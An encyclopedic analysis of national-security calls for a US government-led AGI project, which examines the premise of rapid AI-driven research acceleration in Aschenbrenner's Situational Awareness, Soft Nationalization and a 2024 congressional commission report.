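# National-Security Calls for a Government-Led AGI Project and Their Premise of Rapid AI Acceleration

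## What a government-led AGI project means

A government-led AGI project is any arrangement in which a state directs the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive work. The state might own the project outright or steer a joint venture of private firms. Private companies, most of them American, built the leading AI systems of 2024 and 2025 with little government direction. In those years, essays, commission reports and think-tank papers argued that the United States government should lead or fund the work. Their usual model was the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that produced the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse,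 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

Much of the urgency in calls for a government-led AGI project comes from the speed premise. This is the claim that once AI systems can do AI research, years of progress will happen in months, and neither ordinary regulation nor private firms will be able to cope.

### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, requires only that a system match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Such a system could learn a remote office job about as well as an ordinary new hire. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes AGI as able to do the work of an expert AI researcher or engineer. This difference matters for the premise of rapid acceleration because the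 median person cannot do AI research. A system could meet the DeepMind definition and still do little to speed up AI research, although Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would outdo the best mathematicians at proofs, the best generals at planning, and the best experts in most other fields. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players, does not count because it can only play Go. The DeepMind group uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

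The other terms describe pace. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a company that goes from 1,000 chips to 100,000 has grown by two OOMs. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, has fallen roughly threefold each year. Aschenbrenner gives the trend as half an OOM a year, which is nearly the same, because half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

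Effective compute is computing power multiplied by these efficiency gains. If a company doubles its chips while its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate the current growth rate by multiplying yearly gains in hardware (1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3). The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one OOM a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, also counts improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use. It multiplies the growth of the largest training runs (4.5 times a year) by the same threefold gain in algorithms, then by three again for the later improvements, to get more than thirtyfold a year. Over four years, the gap between tenfold and thirtyfold growth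 compounds to a factor of 81, so it helps to check what each forecast counts before comparing them.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Suppose AIs doing research at a lab discover a way to run AI at half the cost. The lab can then run twice as many of them on the same budget, and they may find the next saving sooner.

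Whether the feedback loop produces runaway growth depends on how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder. If AI ability grows by a constant percentage each year, growth is exponential. If the percentage itself rises as ability rises, growth is hyperbolic and mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. In finite natural systems, frictions normally slow growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues consider it unknown at what point this would happen to automated AI research.

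### Two compressions

The speed premise contains two claims. The first compression would fit about ten years of algorithmic progress, in AI research alone, into one year or less. The second compression would fit about a century of progress across all of science and technology into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of the first argument. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a decade of algorithmic progress comes to five OOMs, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. A leading lab has hundreds of human researchers. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, the computers available around 2027 could run AI researchers equivalent to perhaps 100 million people. Research labor would rise about a millionfold, but he forecasts only a tenfold speed-up because the new researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. Since AI research happens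 on computers, the loop could start without advances in robotics or automated biology laboratories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the second compression, beginning with a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arrive in the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, the Manhattan Project takes three months from launch to Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They expect something similar because of how fast research labor could grow. Each year, running an AI system of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper and the stock of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

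A decade of algorithmic progress in a year and a century of technological progress in a decade are both tenfold accelerations, but they have different requirements. A better training algorithm needs a data center, while a new drug needs trials in patients and a new aircraft needs a factory and test flights. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect an uneven speed-up, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and high-energy physics.

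Aschenbrenner moves quickly between the two compressions. One paragraph of his essay on the intelligence explosion goes from faster machine-learning research to solved robotics, then to leaps across other sciences "within years" and an industrial boom. His later essay on the government project has "a decade's leaps in a year" in one passage and a century of technology in "a few years" in another. If "a few" means five or less, the latter is at least a twentyfold acceleration, and it applies to the fields where physical work is hardest to speed up. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore directly supports the first compression, but it takes further argument to extend that support to the second.

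### How far the state can go

A security partnership is at the weak end of the range. The companies keep their owners and their plans, and the government helps them guard against spies. One argument for at least this much involvement is a RAND Corporation finding, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) without government help. A partnership can include security clearances for staff or government officials stationed inside the company, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It is not a government-led project, because the company still decides what to build.

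Priority ratings and large contracts give the government more control. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, suppliers must fill priority-rated orders before other customers' orders. The president can also compel firms to accept contracts needed for national defense and can control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government might use these powers to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside its own project could train a leading model. The companies would stay private, but the result would be close to nationalization. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

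The next form is a joint venture of merged labs, which is what Aschenbrenner expects for what the essays call "The Project". Cloud providers, AI companies and the government would set it up, perhaps through defense contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a variant that spreads the venture across several allied democracies, out of concern that other states would see a purely national project as a threat to their security.

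Outright nationalization is the strongest form, in which the state takes ownership of the labs and employs their staff. It is also the hardest to carry out, because expropriating a company requires a vote in Congress. The president can tighten export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without one, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* observes.

The most detailed account of the middle ground is *Soft Nationalization*, by Cheng and Katzke (2024) of the research group Convergence Analysis. It predicts that Washington will tighten its control over AI labs step by step as security worries grow, and will turn to full ownership only as a last resort. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ordered from mild to severe. The set for joint work starts with one-off contracts, followed by shared research programs like the Human Genome Project, then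 partnerships that build models for the military, and ends with the government merging the labs into a single federal agency. The set for ownership starts with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25%, followed by a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, then majority control, as at General Motors in 2009, and ends with a complete buyout. A government can move far along one of these scales without moving along the other.

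Cheng and Katzke give reasons to doubt full nationalization. Several AI labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each and are entangled with those companies' other businesses. A takeover would also remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead. Akash, a reader, objected in the comments that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government that truly believed superintelligence was coming would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants control only over certain uses, such as cyber operations and weapons.

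Akash is right that the obstacles shrink as the perceived stakes grow, so how far a government goes will depend partly on whether it accepts that AI will accelerate rapidly. But Cheng's reply explains why even a frightened government might not buy the companies. If it can already decide who uses a model and when, owning shares adds little. The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, likewise emphasizes who has custody of a model and who may release it.

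Projects with the same form can also have different purposes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a project under equally direct state control, but with formal rules for pausing and a board that can block new training runs.

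### Securitization

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the way an issue such as AI comes to justify measures of this kind. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading figures of the Copenhagen School, defines it as a process in which someone with authority presents an issue as an existential threat to something that has a claim to survive, and a relevant audience accepts this as grounds for emergency measures. The speaker is the "securitizing actor" and the thing under threat is the "referent object". Until the audience agrees, there is only a "securitizing move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the idea by comparing terrorism with traffic. Traffic kills many more people each year, but only terrorism has been used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension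 of civil rights.

The call for an AGI Manhattan Project fits the pattern closely. The commission is the securitizing actor, U.S. security is the referent object, and a Chinese lead in AGI is the threat. Congress is the main audience, and a crash program is the emergency measure.

For Wæver, calling a development a security problem is a speech act, like making a promise. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver writes that an official who does this "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Security language also tends to make the problem the state's responsibility, whether or not the state is best placed to solve it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that superintelligence will be easier to securitize than AI that people use every day, because nobody has experience of superintelligence to set against an alarming story.

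Calling an argument a securitizing move describes what the argument does but doesn't settle whether the threat is real. The Copenhagen School generally prefers to move issues back into ordinary politics, but critics have answered that some dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment.

Securitization also does not determine who runs the work. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the US, the EU and China, finds that securitization theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda, but much less well what different governments then do about it. A private effort can be heavily securitized, with export controls, vetted staff and classified research, while its executives still choose what to train and when to release it. In a state-run effort, officials make those choices, either under emergency powers or under the ordinary rules of a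 public research program. Who runs the project therefore affects who can order a halt and who is accountable if nobody does. Aschenbrenner treats the difference as minor, writing that "whether nominally private or not" the AGI effort will be a defense project.

### The main texts, June 2024 to April 2025

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecasts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and recommends an early start.
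- August 2024: Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* predicts gradual state control in place of a single project.
- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends its Manhattan Project-like program to Congress.
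- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.
- March 2025: MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a century of technological progress in under a decade.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research.
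- April 2025: *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

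## The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's case for a government-led project consists mainly of two arguments. In Part II of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI systems able to do AI research would produce superintelligence within about a year. In Part IV, he argues that the US government will have taken charge of the work by then. He gives many of the reasons for the second argument in the essays between those parts, which cover computing clusters, security, alignment and China.

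### Where the forecast starts

Aschenbrenner begins from a forecast that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. He reaches that date in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series, by extending three trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and so had the efficiency of algorithms. The third trend, which he calls "unhobbling", is the removal of obvious limits on what a trained model can do, for instance by letting it use software tools or reason in steps. He expects the three together to produce a jump as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

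Automated researchers would speed up the algorithmic trend in particular, so the argument depends heavily on the half-OOM figure. The best evidence for it comes from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test with nine years of public data. For language models, *Situational Awareness* relies on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a similar rate with wider error bars. By 2024 the leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains.

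Later estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the computation needed to reach a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains made after the main training. The standard estimate is threefold a year. "A decade of algorithmic progress" could therefore mean five orders of magnitude at Aschenbrenner's rate or at least twelve at MIRI's.

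### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner thinks AI research is among the easier expert jobs to automate. A researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, interprets the result and starts again. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

The figure of 100 million automated researchers comes from a footnote in *Situational Awareness* that converts chips into people:

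1. By 2027, AI companies have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour to run.
2. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips can therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, a trillion tokens an hour matches about 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million.
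4. Setting aside half of the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

All of these inputs are rough. A trillion tokens an hour takes about 30 million chips, so 10 million chips would give a third as many researchers. The estimate also assumes that the price per token stays near its 2024 level while the models become far more capable. Aschenbrenner defends this by noting that GPT-4 in 2024 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. The thinking rate is the least certain input. If an AI needs 1,000 tokens to match one minute of human thought, the workforce shrinks to 10 million. Aschenbrenner says the exact figures matter little, and he is right, because even 10 million researchers would outnumber the few hundred at a leading lab by tens of thousands to one.

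The AIs could also think faster than people. Under a rule Aschenbrenner takes from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy that runs 25 times as fast. If the copies already think at five times human speed, 100 million of them become about a million working at roughly 100 times human speed. This cuts total output by four fifths, but each remaining AI does a year of human work in about four days. Aschenbrenner expects new efficiency gains to make up the loss quickly. He points out that only a year after the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times as fast with similar reasoning scores.

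Automated researchers would have other advantages over new hires. A company could train one and copy it, and every copy could know the whole research literature and the result of every experiment the lab had run. Aschenbrenner asks readers to picture 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of its main advances.

### From a millionfold effort to a tenfold pace

The tenfold acceleration he predicts is modest relative to that workforce. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort raised to a fixed power *a*, a tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase in effort means 10 = (10⁶)ᵃ, so *a* = 1/6.

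Taking the sixth root greatly reduces the effect of adding researchers. Doubling their number raises the pace by 12%, multiplying it by ten raises the pace by 47%, and multiplying it by a thousand roughly triples the pace. The sixth root also makes the conclusion less sensitive to errors in the headcount. If the footnote's figure is a hundred times too high, effort rises only 10,000-fold, but the pace still rises 4.6-fold and a decade of progress takes a little over two years.

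Aschenbrenner never gives an exponent, though, and the true relation need not follow a fixed power. If the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, extra researchers add nothing once research reaches that limit. He bases his factor of ten on his judgment that it is "hard to imagine" that automated researchers could not use those chips at least ten times as well as people do.

*Situational Awareness Summarized*, a series of blog posts that condenses the essays, raises the question of why the speedup should be tenfold when it could as easily be a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Aschenbrenner does not derive the figure but treats it as a safe lower bound, which he calls conservative. The same post suggests that 100 million researchers might duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Because the pace rises only with the sixth root of effort, it would still increase 4.6-fold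 even if 99% of the effort were wasted.

Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) in a year would roughly match the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By Aschenbrenner's estimates, that jump combined 3.5 to 4 OOMs of raw computing power with 1 to 2 OOMs of better algorithms. He argues that a second jump of this size, starting from systems that already match expert researchers, would produce superintelligence. His argument assumes that increases in effective compute will add as much ability above the human level as they did below it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a comparable estimate of the gain, with a median of about six OOMs for the first year after full automation if a company goes as fast as it can.

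### Replies to the bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, since automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. But he argues that they would waste much less computing power than human researchers do. Researchers usually test ideas at small scale, and by 2027 an experiment the size of GPT-4 could count as small. One training cluster could run 100,000 of them a year. The first Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Each efficiency gain would also free up computing power for the next experiments.

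The closest thing to evidence for the tenfold figure is an informal estimate from colleagues at AI labs. They agreed that avoiding bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects, a range that reaches ten only at the top. Aschenbrenner adds that better intuition would also help, because senior researchers can often predict a result without running the experiment, and AIs could train on the outcomes of millions of experiments.

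Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of computing power. If he is right, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are of comparable quality, that most of them worked on the wrong problems until recently, and that they cannot see the labs' unpublished methods. He also cites a rumor that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI and still did not pull ahead. This does not settle the matter, because academics differ from lab staff in resources, knowledge and goals, and nobody can tell from their record which of these differences holds them back.

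Large training runs take months, which creates a further delay. Aschenbrenner thinks a lab would do only one or a few during the year, or would use one of its five orders of magnitude to cut a run from months to days. Each new model would then improve on the last by more than before. He finds this "kind of scary" because developers would have fewer intermediate systems to learn from.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. If machines do 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits the overall speed. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time, so a tenfold acceleration needs almost complete automation. Aschenbrenner accepts this point and expects AI to outdo the best engineers at coding while it still has weaknesses elsewhere. He therefore arrives at a slower timetable than his headline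 forecast of AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The last column below multiplies his figures for the pace by the trend of half an OOM a year.

| Period | State of automation | Pace of progress | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | AI engineers with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1 OOM |
| 2027/28 | AI can do over 90% of research work | Over 3 times | Over 1.5 OOMs |
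| 2028/29 | Full automation | Over 10 times | Over 5 OOMs |

*Situational Awareness Summarized* fairly objects that Aschenbrenner gives no real argument for a delay of only a few years. He extrapolates from how quickly models had been improving and guesses that one more generation would close the gaps. He has kept to that timeline since. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his investor letter of November 2026 forecasts about three years of AI progress in 2027, which fits the middle row. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, so he has a financial stake in how investors see AI.

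Algorithmic efficiency can't improve forever. Aschenbrenner notes that 25 more OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd. Five OOMs would mean training it with a tenth or less of the computation used for GPT-2. That is still an enormous gain, and his evidence that it is possible is indirect. He points out that people learn from far less data than language models do, that a 2024 model such as Llama 3 uses as much computation on the word "and" as on the answer to a hard question, and that algorithms improved by about five OOMs over the previous decade.

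The last bottleneck is that ideas get harder to find. In one version of this objection, automated researchers would only keep progress at its old rate. Aschenbrenner calls this a "knife-edge" assumption, because in four years a lab might need thousands of researchers to hold that pace but would have the equivalent of 100 million.

"Situational Awareness" uses a rough calculation to answer the objection that an initial burst of progress would fizzle out. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. A leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold over a similar period, from tens of people to hundreds, and progress held steady. A 100-fold gain therefore seems to make the next one about ten times harder. But once AIs do the research, a 100-fold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 100 times as many researchers. The supply of researchers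 then grows faster than the need for them, so progress sustains itself.

This calculation assumes that all past progress came from staff. Training compute also grew by about half an OOM a year, or 100-fold over four years, and the compute available for experiments presumably grew with it. Aschenbrenner himself treats experiments as the other essential input. If larger experiments produced much of the progress, extra researchers would contribute less than he infers. He also argues that even if the loop cannot sustain itself, a one-time millionfold increase in effort could bring several OOMs before diminishing returns set in. That would be enough for his forecast for the year.

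### From AI research to everything else

Aschenbrenner gets from the first compression to the second in several further steps. Automated researchers first remove the remaining obstacles to AI doing other intellectual jobs. They then solve robotics, which he considers mainly a software problem because robot hardware is already close to good enough. In factories, AI at first directs human workers, and then robots replace them entirely. A billion AI scientists and engineers, with robots to do the physical work, do a century of research in less than a decade. Finally, robot factories build more robot factories, and the economy grows by 30% a year or more.

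He gives far less arithmetic for these steps. He supports the first compression with a trend, a price per token and a headcount. For the second, he offers a table based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the doubling time of the world economy falls from 230,000 years in the age of hunting to 15 years under modern industry. The table shows that growth has sped up before, but it gives no reason to expect the next change around 2030.

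On slow physical experiments, he writes that robots could move at ten times human speed and that superintelligences would do as much as possible in simulation. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A predicted shape can save laboratory work, but it does not show whether a drug is safe in people. He allows a few years' delay for robots, and more for regulation and public resistance.

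Aschenbrenner expects less delay in military work, because competition between countries might force governments to remove the obstacles. He believes that fitting a century of weapons development into a decade would give the leading country a decisive advantage. This belief connects his forecast about research to his argument for a government-led project.

### How Washington gets involved

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to do very little until the danger is obvious, and then to act all at once. He compares this to Covid. In his telling, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows in early 2020, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee and $6,000 for the physicist Enrico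 Fermi's experiments. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, months after a British report had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

"Situational Awareness" lists several events that could make Washington take AGI seriously. AI might help amateurs make bioweapons, or might break into critical computer systems by itself. Investigators might find Chinese spies in the labs. Large technology companies might earn over $100 billion a year from AI by 2025 or 2026. The revenue forecast was too high. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review that Anthropic's Claude model largely carried out, put the best figure in March 2026 at $60 billion.

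Aschenbrenner expects officials to start debating an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and The Project to be underway by 2028 at the latest. On his slower timetable, AI progress would by then be only about two or three times its old pace. The government would be acting because it expected an intelligence explosion, before progress had sped up tenfold.

### Five reasons for The Project

Aschenbrenner gives the most attention to the threat of theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he distinguishes between stealing a model's weights and stealing the methods used to build it. He argues that the methods need protection first, because the labs were already working out in 2024 how to build AGI. He estimates that these methods could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The weights matter most just before an intelligence explosion. If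 China stole an automated AI researcher at that point, it could run copies of it and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been years behind.

Private companies can keep secrets from ordinary spies, as trading firms do even though an employee could give away their most valuable ideas in an hour's conversation. But Aschenbrenner thinks that stopping a determined foreign state requires a government, which can investigate employees thoroughly, imprison people who leak, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort, and that getting the odds below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

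Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is "in some sense" enough to make The Project necessary. The qualification matters because the risk of theft makes a strong case for a security partnership, in which companies still decide what to train, but he needs at least one of his other reasons to justify government control of the research.

One of these is the chain of command. Aschenbrenner does not want a chief executive to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Once AI does most of a lab's work, its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without help from the staff. He would rather trust courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, since they have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board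 fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week.

His own essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, weakens this argument. He warns in it that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings. By the same reasoning, a president with such machines would no longer need generals to carry out illegal orders. The old restraints work partly because a ruler needs many people to cooperate, and automation removes that need for governments as well as companies. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for The Project's key officials but leaves most of the new safeguards for others to design.

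He relies on the speed premise most openly when discussing safety. He concedes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", but thinks an intelligence explosion would leave no time to write safety standards and take them through a bureaucracy. He imagines that tests of the newest system give unclear results, and the cautious choice is to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. At ten times the normal pace, the delay would mean giving up two and a half years of ordinary progress, and someone would have to decide with poor information.

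Competing companies would find such a delay hard because a lab that stops loses ground to the others, whereas a merged project would have no domestic rival. This is an argument for having one decision-maker, but it does not show that the government would be a good one. Aschenbrenner admits that he is "not confident" in the government's competence, but he thinks startups would be worse.

He also wants a single project in order to win the race with China. It could pool scientists and chips, build the largest clusters in the United States and protect them from sabotage. He values a lead for its military advantage and for the time it would give the country to work on safety. With a two-year lead, the country could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it could hardly stop at all. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time, because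 if a head start of a few months might be decisive, each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

His last reason is nonproliferation. Even if the United States won, Russia, Iran, North Korea or terrorists might later use superintelligence to develop weapons with which they could hold the world hostage. Aschenbrenner wants the government to stop them, by force if necessary, and to use its own systems to strengthen the country's defenses against hacking and biological attack. No company has the authority to do this. However, a government can enforce nonproliferation without running the labs, just as it already controls the spread of nuclear material while private companies operate power plants.

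### Allies, rivals and shared benefits

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to work in a coalition of democracies, modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that agreement, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. In the AI version, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip industry, and NATO members would add industrial capacity. He expects the allies to provide some checks and balances on how the coalition uses superintelligence.

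Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a different offer, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get a similar offer once the United States was clearly going to win. Aschenbrenner reasons that Beijing would then have no better choice.

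The timing makes this deal difficult. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that China has good reason to sabotage the project before an American victory is certain. Once it is certain, nobody could force the United States to keep its promise. The Soviet Union did not need that kind of trust under the nuclear treaty, because it kept its own weapons.

At home, private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

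### The prediction and the recommendation

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he also calls The Project the only sane option. Either claim could be true without the other. The government might take over the labs and handle superintelligence badly, or it might stay out when it should have stepped in.

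He supports the prediction with historical precedents and the intuition that the federal government would obviously step in if a company built superintelligence tomorrow. It probably would, but he predicts heavy involvement only "in one form or another", which could mean anything from security guards to nationalization. His precedents give little support for the more specific forecast of a merged lab under government direction. In 2020, for instance, the government spent heavily on Covid vaccines but left the companies that made them in private hands.

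In the closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls the scenario in the series the most likely one and warns that the error bars are very large. The most likely of many scenarios can still have less than a 50% chance of happening.

Aschenbrenner argues for a government-led project mostly by comparing it with startups that race each other under poor security. He spends much less time on other options, such as a security partnership with private labs, and he dismisses an indefinite pause as naive. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for neglecting a pause and argues that he is helping to create the security threat he claims only to describe.

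He also uses the prediction to support the recommendation. If the government is going to take over anyway, he argues, it should start a couple of years early, while there is still time to secure the labs and prepare officials. This is sensible advice if the takeover is inevitable. If it is not, starting early could create a project that would otherwise never have existed, and the case for it has to rest on the five reasons alone. Aschenbrenner writes that whether The Project will be competent is perhaps the most important open question, and that almost nobody has worked on how to organize it.

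## What commissions and think tanks wrote, and where their speed claims came from

Between November 2024 and April 2025, a congressional commission, a think tank, a security consultancy and two former officials each published plans for a national AGI program. Only the consultancy, Gladstone AI, used an argument like Aschenbrenner's, that AI would soon speed up AI research. The others gave different reasons for acting, and the commission gave very few.

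### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* on November 19, 2024. Its call for an AGI program is the first recommendation in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels for defense orders, for items that AI development needs. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball explains that the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, for the chips already in American data centers and for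 equipment such as electrical transformers. The government could not seize a company's assets, but Ball thinks the rating would still bring it close to command-and-control power over any resource it considered necessary for AGI.

The recommendation defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most authors use the term AGI for the first part of that definition and would call the second superintelligence. Aschenbrenner devotes an essay to how quickly AI would get from one to the other. The commission's definition leaves out that transition, because a system that meets it is already superintelligent.

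The chapter's general case rests on first-mover advantage, the idea that whichever country leads in certain technologies will gain military power and collect the economic rewards for decades. It doesn't argue that AI will automate AI research. For AI, the commission cites a McKinsey estimate of up to $4.4 trillion a year in added value for the world economy. It also lists military uses such as faster analysis of satellite images, automatic target recognition and cheaper propaganda. These uses don't require AGI. In a sample of 119 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4% for command and control.

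The commission comes closest to a claim about speed when it says AI could be an "accelerant" on discovery in biotechnology. It relies on testimony from Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a separate national commission on biotechnology, and on claims by companies. Insilico Medicine, for example, says it used AI to cut a multiyear drug discovery process to 18 months. If true, this is a large gain in one part of one industry, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

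The chapter describes two feedback loops, one through customers and one through data, and neither involves AI doing research. Companies that buy Nvidia's chips write software for them, which gives them a reason to buy more. Chinese surveillance produces data that can improve Chinese AI, which may then improve the surveillance.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program to colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States must be the first mover. He wanted to act on the assumption that China could surprise everyone at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. Asked about losing control of AGI, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

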